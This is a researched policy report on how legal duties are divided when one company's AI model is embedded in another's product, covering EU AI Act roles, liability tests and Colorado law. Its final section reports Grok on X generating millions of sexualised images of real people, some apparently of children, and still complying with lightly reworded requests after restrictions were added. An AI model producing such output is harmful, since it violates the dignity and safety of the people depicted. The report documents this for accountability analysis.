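# Who bears the compliance burden when a general-purpose AI model is embedded in another product

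## How duties are divided when one company's model sits inside another's product

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The model developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. An integrator is a company that builds someone else's model into its own product or service. One model may answer a child's questions inside a toy, write copy for an advertising platform and handle returns for a shop, and its developer may know little about any of these uses. When one of these products gives harmful output, more than one company has contributed to it.

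The compliance burden of a product with an embedded AI model is the duty to prevent harmful output, disclose that AI is in use, keep records, report what goes wrong, and compensate people for their losses. Each of these duties costs money. One company can carry all of them, but several companies often share them.

Much depends on the difference between a model and a product. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. To show why the distinction matters, they cite AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene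 material. The court blamed the app's makers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts added around the model had led it to produce the obscene output.

### One request and the companies behind it

Suppose a customer uses the chatbot in a shop's app to ask whether she can still return a kettle she bought five weeks ago. The shop rents the chatbot software from an integrator, which makes the shop a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work. The integrator's software adds standing instructions to the customer's question, perhaps with the shop's returns policy, and sends the whole text to a model through a cloud API, meaning paid access to a model that stays on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company. The app then displays the model's answer, which gives a thirty-day limit for returns, although the shop accepts them for sixty days.

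In a typical arrangement of this kind, the six participants have the following views and powers.

| Participant | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's behaviour in tests; traffic on its own servers, where its contracts allow it to look | Training, refusals, server-side filters, who may buy access |
| Cloud host | The account and its volume of use | Whether the account stays open; any filter it offers with the model |
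| Integrator | Its own instructions, the conversations, the finished product | Instructions, reference documents, range of topics, age checks, choice of model |
| Store or platform | The app, its description, users' complaints | Whether the app stays on sale, and for what ages |
| Deployer (the shop) | Its own policies, its customers' complaints, often the transcripts | Which product it buys, the settings the integrator offers, how often staff check |
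| End user (the customer) | The answer | The question, and sometimes a setting |

One company may fill several of these rows, and a large technology firm may fill most of them. The rows also change over time. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, notes that developers keep updating parameters, safety layers and instructions after release, while companies further along the supply chain change the reference documents and prompts. A regulator who inspects the chatbot one week may therefore see a different system from the one customers use the next.

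Companies in the chain can see less of each other's work than the table suggests. Several of them may each add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation sees only the prompt it wrote. If the shop's chatbot began to treat one group of customers worse than another, neither the shop nor the integrator could tell whether its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination caused the problem. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar problem for a firm that must explain its predictions. The firm cannot probe a supplier's model as it would its own, so it has to rely on whatever explanation the supplier gives. Companies see little of the chain beyond the partners they have contracts with, a limit that Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*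 (2026) also uses the term.

### Knowing the model and knowing the use

The basic difficulty is that neither the developer nor the integrator knows both the model and how it is used. The developer of the shop's model may know that it sometimes makes up a plausible number when information is missing, but not that a customer is asking about a kettle. The integrator and the shop know the returns policy, but probably not how often the model departs from a document it has been given.

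Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a business that uses AI may be unaware of risks that others built in. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when one company's component meets another's, and so first appear in use. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would still leave primary responsibility with the business that uses the AI, and add duties for the others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

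The usual remedy is documentation. The developer writes a model card, which describes the model's training data, intended uses and known failures. The integrator uses it to assess its own product and then writes instructions for the deployer. This helps when confidentiality is the problem, if the developer is candid. It helps much less with risks that nobody has noticed or that appear only in the finished product. Someone has to test that product, and the integrator is usually the first to have it. That seems the strongest practical reason for giving integrators duties of their own, however good the developer's documents are.

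### Four duties, and who ends up with each

Prevention is one part of the compliance burden, and for the shop's chatbot it falls on several companies. The developer can train the model to make things up less often, the integrator can give it the correct policy and block questions unrelated to shopping, and the shop can have staff read a sample of conversations.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that does not check whether its supplier has set the agent up properly may itself break the law. The guidance also calls for regular human review and for quick changes to prompts when the agent keeps giving wrong information, for example about cancellation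 rights.

The duty to disclose AI use falls most naturally on the shop, because it deals with the customer. The CMA wants businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. But the integrator designed the chat window, and if it left no place for an AI label, the shop has to ask the integrator to add one.

Record-keeping tends to fall to yet another party. The integrator probably holds the transcripts, while the shop receives the complaint. Only the developer could spot the same fault across hundreds of unrelated products, and only if the other companies pass reports back to it. If a shop corrects one wrong answer for its own customer and tells nobody, the other products built on the same model stay unchanged.

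Payment is the easiest part to shift between companies, because the one that compensates the customer need not be the one that finally bears the cost. Under British consumer law, the shop risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers affected. Whether it can recover the money from the integrator, and the integrator from the developer, depends largely on their contracts. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the split between a developer and the company that offers the product as mainly a matter for contract, since both are probably corporations that can negotiate before the harm or settle after it. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A two-person software firm on a developer's standard terms has less room to negotiate than Microsoft had. Such a contract also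 settles only how the companies share the loss, and does not by itself get the injured person paid.

An injured customer's protection depends on the rule for shared fault. Nguyen and colleagues consider a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the rich one pays $1,000 and the victim can collect the other $98,000 only if the poor one has it. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. If the integrator has gone bankrupt, the choice of rule may matter more to the customer than any finding about who was careless.

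Some of the burden can also fall on people at the end of the chain. The same researchers had 199 Americans act as jurors in accident scenarios involving generative AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice, and 36% of them assigned some blame to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, so they had to reassign that share. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on the method of counting, blame shifted to the victim or to the person who had used the AI. Each scenario included only one company, so the experiment didn't test how jurors would divide fault between a developer and an integrator. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to the relative fault of each, but only in state discrimination suits over important decisions that automated tools influenced.

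### Tests for dividing the duties

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sets out four of the principles that writers have proposed for dividing compliance duties, and uses them to explain why the Act gives model developers, integrators and deployers separate legal roles.

The more control a company has over how the AI works, the more it should do to prevent harm. Developers control training and built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses the product, for what, and whether a human checks the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this idea to each layer of the system, assigning liability for a failed layer to whoever controls it. Under this approach, a downstream company is not responsible for layers it cannot control, even if a document names it as the system's owner.

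Under the principle of foreseeability, a duty belongs with the party that could reasonably have anticipated the harm. A developer can foresee that a language model will sometimes produce toxic text. An employer that uses the model to screen job applicants should foresee discrimination. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) identifies a weakness in this principle: the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm than the developer of a single-task tool, and courts usually limit liability to what was foreseeable. The general-purpose developer could therefore use its model's generality as a defence.

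Those who profit from AI should bear a proportionate share of its costs, much as polluters pay for cleanup. A bank that saves money by automating credit decisions should spend some of the savings checking them.

A duty should go to a party with the skill, money and technical access to carry it out. If a model repeats personal data from its training set, the developer can reduce the problem through training or filters, while a company that rents the model can do little about it. However, only a hospital can check a diagnostic tool against its own patients.

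Calabresi and Melamed set out an economic test in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). To minimise the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents, they argue, the law should put accident costs on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them", which lawyers now call the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody is sure who that is, the costs should go to the party that can most easily bargain with the cheapest avoider and induce it to act. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, applies the test to AI in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and argues that a developer may sometimes be the cheapest cost avoider even where someone else added the dangerous element. A reviewer of Sharkey's work on Jotwell mentions that the opacity of AI is less of a problem under this test, since a court need only work out how to lower the cost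 of accidents. Calabresi and Melamed also listed the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as grounds separate from efficiency.

In the kettle example, control and cost both point to the integrator, which can put the correct returns period into the chatbot's instructions in a few minutes, while the developer cannot do so for every shop. Benefit does not single out any company, because all three earn something from the chatbot. Foreseeability barely narrows the choice, since everyone in the trade knows that language models make things up.

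The control and capability tests conflict more sharply for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's duties shrink at release under the control test, because it no longer governs what people do with the files, but under the capability test it keeps the duty to fix faults in the base model because it remains best able to do so. Teichmann proposes that a small firm adapting such a model should document the model's limits and test the narrower use, leaving fundamental improvements to the original developer. That is sensible, but Teichmann gives no general reason for putting capability first.

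The economic test can also give opposite answers for different harms. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find the developer the least-cost avoider, and that the operator's role shrinks as models act more independently and as the developer's informational advantage grows. This seems right for disasters, the paper's subject, but wrong for an error such as a misstated returns period. The test gives clearer results when courts and regulators apply it to each kind of failure separately instead of looking for a single responsible company per product.

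A rule that covers only some companies works poorly when others could also reduce the harm, since those left out have less reason to spend on safety. Two economic models differ on how serious this is. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), integrators bear safety costs and will pay more for a safer model, so a burden placed on them also affects the developer through the price. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the technology. When the regulator set a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, safety fell below the unregulated level in two of three domains. Rules for both companies avoided this. Neither result comes from measuring real firms, but together they give reason to doubt that duties on integrators alone will reliably lead the developer to invest in safety.

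### Defaults, and who sets them

A default is how a product behaves if nobody changes a setting. A safer default produces less harmful output in ordinary and foreseeable use. The shop chatbot's defaults include whether it identifies itself as AI, whether it will discuss medicines or politics, and whether it can refuse a refund without staff reviewing the case.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, one contributor argues that a design change that guards against user error is often economically efficient, because the maker makes it once and users no longer have to be constantly careful. The contributor argues that deliberate misuse is different, because a person can easily refrain from malice, while the maker faces an intelligent opponent who adapts. This is a reasonable starting point, but it does little for third parties whom a malicious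 user harms.

Users are also a weak final safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software companies have in some contexts shifted risk management onto end users, which undermines safety when those users lack practical control. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who is subject to AI without knowing it. The patient has no settings to adjust and so depends entirely on the product's defaults.

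Several companies choose defaults in turn. The developer sets how the model behaves without special instructions, the integrator narrows or widens that behavior, and the deployer adjusts whatever the integrator left open. A careless integrator passes on the developer's choices unchanged, including those made for adult office workers.

How much control the developer keeps depends on how its model reaches other products. It has the most control when the model is built into a platform it also owns, because it can change the model, the interface and the rules for users on the same day. Through a cloud API, it can still update the model, filter requests and cut off a customer, but the integrator decides what the product looks like and who may use it. An app store adds a distributor that can refuse or remove the app, usually without any access to the model, and the developer has only the control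 its contract with the app's maker gives it. After an open-weight release, the developer has almost no control. Anyone with the files can remove a refusal the developer trained in, and whoever altered them last sets the default.

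## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models, products and business users

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives developers, integrators and deployers separate legal duties. The Commission's first draft had no rules for developers of general-purpose models. It was written for AI systems with a fixed purpose, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and placed most of the duties on whoever sold the system. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes the argument that followed. Companies building products argued that they could not be responsible for risks inside a model they had bought. Model developers replied that those risks materialised only once the model was part of a product. To keep each side from blaming the other, lawmakers added a separate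 set of rules for the models.

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever places a model or an AI system on the market under its own name, so one product can have two providers. In the kettle example, the developer is the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the chatbot and the shop is the deployer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept these roles but postponed many of the duties attached to them and changed who enforces some of the rest.

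### What a model developer owes

It is hard to measure whether a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

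Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to integrators, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Some open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties.

The duty to inform integrators under Article 53(1)(b) matters most for how the compliance burden is divided. The developer must offer this information without being asked and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the information covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and input and output formats, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The stated purpose is to let integrators understand what the model can and cannot do, but the list omits measured error rates,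 which the integrator of the shop's chatbot would need most.

None of the four duties requires the developer to make the model's output safe. Only Article 55 imposes a duty of that kind, and it covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the models against theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the classification, because the Commission regards them as part of compliance and not as evidence that the risk is absent.

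Even Article 55 is a poor fit for the kettle example, because a wrong returns period is not a systemic risk at Union level, and neither are most failures in a single product. If the Act makes such errors rarer, it will usually have to do so through a duty on the integrator or the deployer.

### What the integrator and the business user owe

Under the EU AI Act, the duties for products and business users depend on how the AI is used. The heavy ones apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself a regulated product, if that product needs an outside safety assessment. The second covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

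The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, and design it so that people can oversee it and it records events automatically. Before sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. After sale, it must monitor performance and report serious incidents within fifteen days, or sooner in the gravest cases. The integrator usually has to provide these product-level safeguards.

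Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. An employer that uses a CV-ranking tool, for example, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant to the tool's purpose. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. If a serious incident occurs, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can demand that the deployer explain the system's part in it.

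The shop with the chatbot has none of these duties, because answering questions about returns is not a listed use. Its integrator must build the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with AI. Both companies must help their staff learn about AI, though the 2026 amendments softened this duty so that they need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which cover all AI systems, the integrator must also warn the authorities if it has reason to believe that the chatbot endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also prohibits certain practices, to which the amendments added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, but it has few other rules for an ordinary consumer chatbot. Whether the chatbot ships with a safer default depends mostly on its maker and on consumer law.

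### Dates and fines

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to fine model providers; most of the rest of the Act |
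| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual images; marking of AI-made content by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The postponed part of the Act includes Articles 25 and 26. For another year, therefore, a company that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool will not become the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer using the tool will have no Article 26 duties. Model developers are the furthest removed from the job applicant, but they already face enforcement, so the duties now in force fall mainly on them.

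High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type are exempt too. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. An integrator that sells a recruiting tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged, which gives it a reason to finish before the rules start and avoid significant design improvements afterwards.

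The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches by system providers and deployers it is €15 million or 3%, and for misleading the authorities €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies in each case, except that small and medium-sized firms face the lower one. The 2026 amendments extended this exception, but not for prohibited practices, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling for an ordinary breach fell from €15 million to €3 million. Model providers face fines of up to €15 million or 3% under a separate article, which has no lower ceiling for smaller firms.

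### How a customer becomes the provider of a system

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on sale, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can change an AI system's purpose without changing the system itself. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed set of instructions, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The model and the chat system are unchanged, but the company has given them a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the conformity assessment.

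Other cases are less clear. Suppose the company licenses the same chat system as an assistant for all its staff. People in the personnel department still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for a table comparing candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr doubts that this use is clearly enough connected to recruitment to change anyone's role. If it is, a great many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems, but if it is not, an employer could get much of the effect of a ranking tool without the duties. AI agents make the problem harder because Article 25 assumes that somebody chose the system's purpose, whereas an agent connected to a company's files might begin doing recruitment work that nobody had deliberately assigned to it.

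A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose that was assessed. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if it merely extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it each year on recent applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through a menu that the vendor supplied.

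Much depends on what the vendor foresaw when it assessed the product. A vendor that assesses its product for a broad range of uses and settings stays responsible for more of the later changes, while a narrow assessment leaves the customer closer to becoming a provider. The vendor chooses the scope before the sale, and a small customer may not notice it. When the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, it also has to ask whether it foresaw that change, because the predictions can change a great deal even if the rest of the product stays the same.

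Risk can change even when no one's legal role does. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second, from another vendor, uses that score to decide how sensitive its warnings should be on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, within limits it had declared in advance. The scores improve for elderly patients, but their meaning changes slightly, so the second system's warnings may get worse. This can happen without a substantial modification to either product.

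### What the previous provider still has to do

When the provider role passes to another party, the earlier provider is no longer responsible for that system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The list for model developers leaves out these limitations and failure modes. Breaches of the duty to help now carry fines.

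An earlier provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company that builds a recruiting tool in breach of such a term would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the evidence needed to meet them. That may be fair to a seller that meant the restriction, but a seller could also add it to its standard terms and keep collecting fees from recruiters.

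Article 25(4) applies when a supplier provides a model, tool or service for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Article 25(4) gives suppliers no way to opt out, as earlier providers can. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they knew of the use and accepted it. That exception seems essential, because without it the stronger party could avoid the written agreement.

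The same paper points out that a recruiter may have a contract with the company that sells the chat system but none with the developer of the model inside it, and may not even know who the developer is. Schnurr would have each company pass information to its direct customer, down the chain of existing contracts. This is more workable than expecting the recruiter to sign agreements with every company upstream, but one uncooperative company in the middle can keep the information from everyone below it. The text of Article 25(4) also gives the companies further up no clear duty towards one another.

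### When an integrator becomes the model's provider

A company's role can also change under the rules for models, which already apply because they do not depend on Article 25. A company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on additional data), may become the provider of the modified model. The Act does not define when this happens. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

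Suppose a developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁴. An integrator fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations with 10²¹ operations. This is a thousandth of the threshold, so the developer remains the only model provider. The integrator still has any duties that apply to the system it builds.

If the integrator does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces it with a fixed number. The threshold then becomes one third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model, and one third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk. The 10²¹ in the example is still well below the lower threshold.

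If the integrator had made a heavier modification using 10²³ operations, it would have used a tenth of the true threshold but three times the substitute one. It would have become a model provider only if the developer had not disclosed its training compute. The substitute will usually be stricter than the real test because it is based on the smallest amount of compute that normally puts a model in its category. A developer's failure to disclose can therefore place a provider's duties on the modifier, while the calculation adds no burden for the developer.

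The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold, so the question will not arise for most integrators. When a modification does reach it, the modifier's duties are limited to documenting its own changes and the new training data. However, a company whose changes to a systemic-risk model reach the threshold takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee how so large a change will alter the risk.

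Compute is a convenient measure because the parties can calculate it and because a given amount of new data takes more compute to train into a larger model. But it is a weak measure of harm. Meyers and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, are making compute a poorer guide to risk. A short training run that weakens a model's refusals can do the public more harm than a long one that teaches it insurance terminology. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission promises to look at each case, so it could still treat the short run as significant, though an integrator reading the one-third rule would not expect that.

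An integrator can also become the model provider without changing the model. Normally, a developer that supplies its model outside the EU becomes a model provider under the Act once somebody puts a product containing the model on the EU market. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the distribution and use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the integrator that brings the product to the EU counts as the model's provider instead.

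A developer in California might license a model to a software firm in Seoul on terms that exclude the EU. If the firm builds a language-learning app on the model and sells it in France, the firm has to document how the model was trained, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The Commission limits a fine-tuner's duties to the fine-tuning, but it sets no such limit for this case. In practice, the firm has to get the developer's cooperation, choose another model or stay out of France. The rule closes a loophole, since otherwise no company would answer for the model, but it gives the duty to a company that is badly placed to perform it under the capability test described earlier.

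### Who supervises the finished product

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities usually supervise finished systems, but the final text of Article 75 assigns two kinds to the AI Office. The first is a system whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside it. The second is a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, regardless of who built the model.

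| Arrangement | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the product | Supervisor of the business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells its own chatbot to a shop | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| An independent integrator builds the chatbot on the developer's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| A very large platform builds another company's model into its service | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, if the user belongs to the platform's group; otherwise national authority |

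National authorities keep responsibility for some systems of the first kind, namely those related to regulated products, those for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The division already applies to the transparency rules and the prohibitions, whose enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to a Commission notice posted on the Dutch site 1848 under the title *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

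Under this arrangement, a company that owns both layers does not have to deal with separate supervisors, and one office can see both. When the integrator is independent, the national authority that inspects the chatbot has no direct power over the model. If it suspects the model is at fault, it can have the AI Office request the developer's documentation. Knowledge is therefore split among the regulators, as it is among the companies.

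For AI systems inside very large platforms, the starting point is the risk assessment, mitigation and audit that the DSA already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards whether the system breaks the AI Act.

### What nobody has to pass on

Critics have focused on what happens after release. Meyers and colleagues note that the provider of a model without systemic risk has no duty to monitor it once it is on the market or to report serious incidents, even if someone dies after using a product built on the model. If the product is not high-risk, the only duty to report falls on the system's provider, under the general market surveillance rules.

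A company may also not learn of a fault that another company has found. Suppose a model without systemic risk runs inside twenty health apps, and one integrator discovers that it sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. The integrator may have to tell the authorities, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the developer. If the developer does hear of the fault, it has no specific duty to warn the companies behind the other nineteen apps. If the model had systemic risk, the developer would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office, but not to the integrators. Integrators with enough bargaining power could negotiate contracts that require these warnings.

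The evidence problem is most serious in high-risk uses. Providers must keep their systems' automatic logs only to the extent that they control those logs. Schnurr reports that an integrator using a model through a cloud API typically has no access to the logs recorded at the model, and that one renting cloud services may have only partial access. A deployer, such as an employer that has to explain to a rejected applicant what part the system played, may hold the score and the CV but nothing that shows why the model produced that score. Article 25(4) lets the integrator negotiate for the relevant records, but it gives neither the employer nor the applicant a claim on the model's developer.

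Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have made these omissions to spare developers below the systemic-risk line from monitoring all their customers' products, and to leave the duty with those best able to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the system. Schnurr adds that broad or speculative requests from many customers would impose considerable costs on a supplier. If its obligations were uncertain, it might refuse to supply high-risk products at all, including medical ones where AI could do a lot of good. The European Parliament and Council applied similar reasoning to small firms generally when they simplified documentation and lowered fines for them.

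The argument is strong against a duty to watch every customer but much weaker against a duty to forward a report the developer already has, which costs little and could stop the same failure elsewhere. The systemic-risk threshold also does not separate small firms from large ones, because it measures the compute used to train a model, not the developer's size. To help small firms, lawmakers could relieve them directly, as they did with the fines on system providers and deployers.

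The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published all three papers. Amazon and Microsoft supported the 2025 paper, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the two from 2026. Schnurr's proposal to limit Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract would benefit large suppliers, so it deserves some caution. The criticism that model providers owe too little after release is more persuasive because it runs against those companies' interests.

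Colorado has divided the duties between two roles instead of three. Its 2024 AI law covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give deployers documentation of known risks, while deployers had to assess the effects of their systems and offer people a way to appeal. The legislature postponed that law and then, in 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. Under the new law, developers still supply documentation, and deployers tell people about the automated tool and explain unfavourable results. These duties arise from a tool's use in a particular kind of decision, whereas an EU model provider owes its documentation before anyone has decided what to use the model for. The AI Act also has no counterpart to Colorado's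 rule on shared fault and leaves such questions to other law.

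## Grok inside X: one owner for the model and the platform

Many of the gaps in the AI Act arise when different companies control different parts of one product. Grok, the chatbot on X, was not divided this way. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed the Grok models, built the chatbot on them and owned X, the social network formerly known as Twitter. Users can address a request to Grok's account there, and the answer appears as a public post. One group was therefore model developer, integrator and platform, the arrangement that gives a developer the most control. Only the person who typed the request was outside the group. If control over the whole chain were enough to produce a safer default, Grok should have had one.

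### From launch to restriction

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that altered photographs of real people on request, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could tell Grok to undress a person, put them in a bikini or change their pose. The product already allowed sexual content through "Spicy Mode", which xAI had added in August, according to TechSpot.

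Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. On 6 January, X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history.

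*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January a post from Grok's account had conceded "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The post was the chatbot's output, not a company statement, and the feature stayed open to everyone for several more days. On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X limited it to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism noted that paying users could still digitally undress strangers.

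X added technical restrictions on 14 January, sixteen days after the launch, and announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. When Conger and colleagues checked, Grok mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

These limits covered the account on X, but Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that the app continued to undress real people in images. Campaigners called on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. xAI had evidently found a way to refuse such requests on X but had not applied it to the separate Grok app.

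### Two counts of the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample (65%) met this definition, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, that comes to about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appear to show children.

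Conger and colleagues at the Times used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexual images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days. Much of the gap between this figure and CCDH's 65% probably comes from definitions, because CCDH also counted images of men and children. TechSpot cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who put the share at 85%.

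Sampling error hardly matters for CCDH's larger estimate, which could be off by about 30,000 in either direction. It matters more for the smaller estimate, because the sample contained 101 such images but could easily have contained 80 or 120, so the total might lie between about 19,000 and 28,000.

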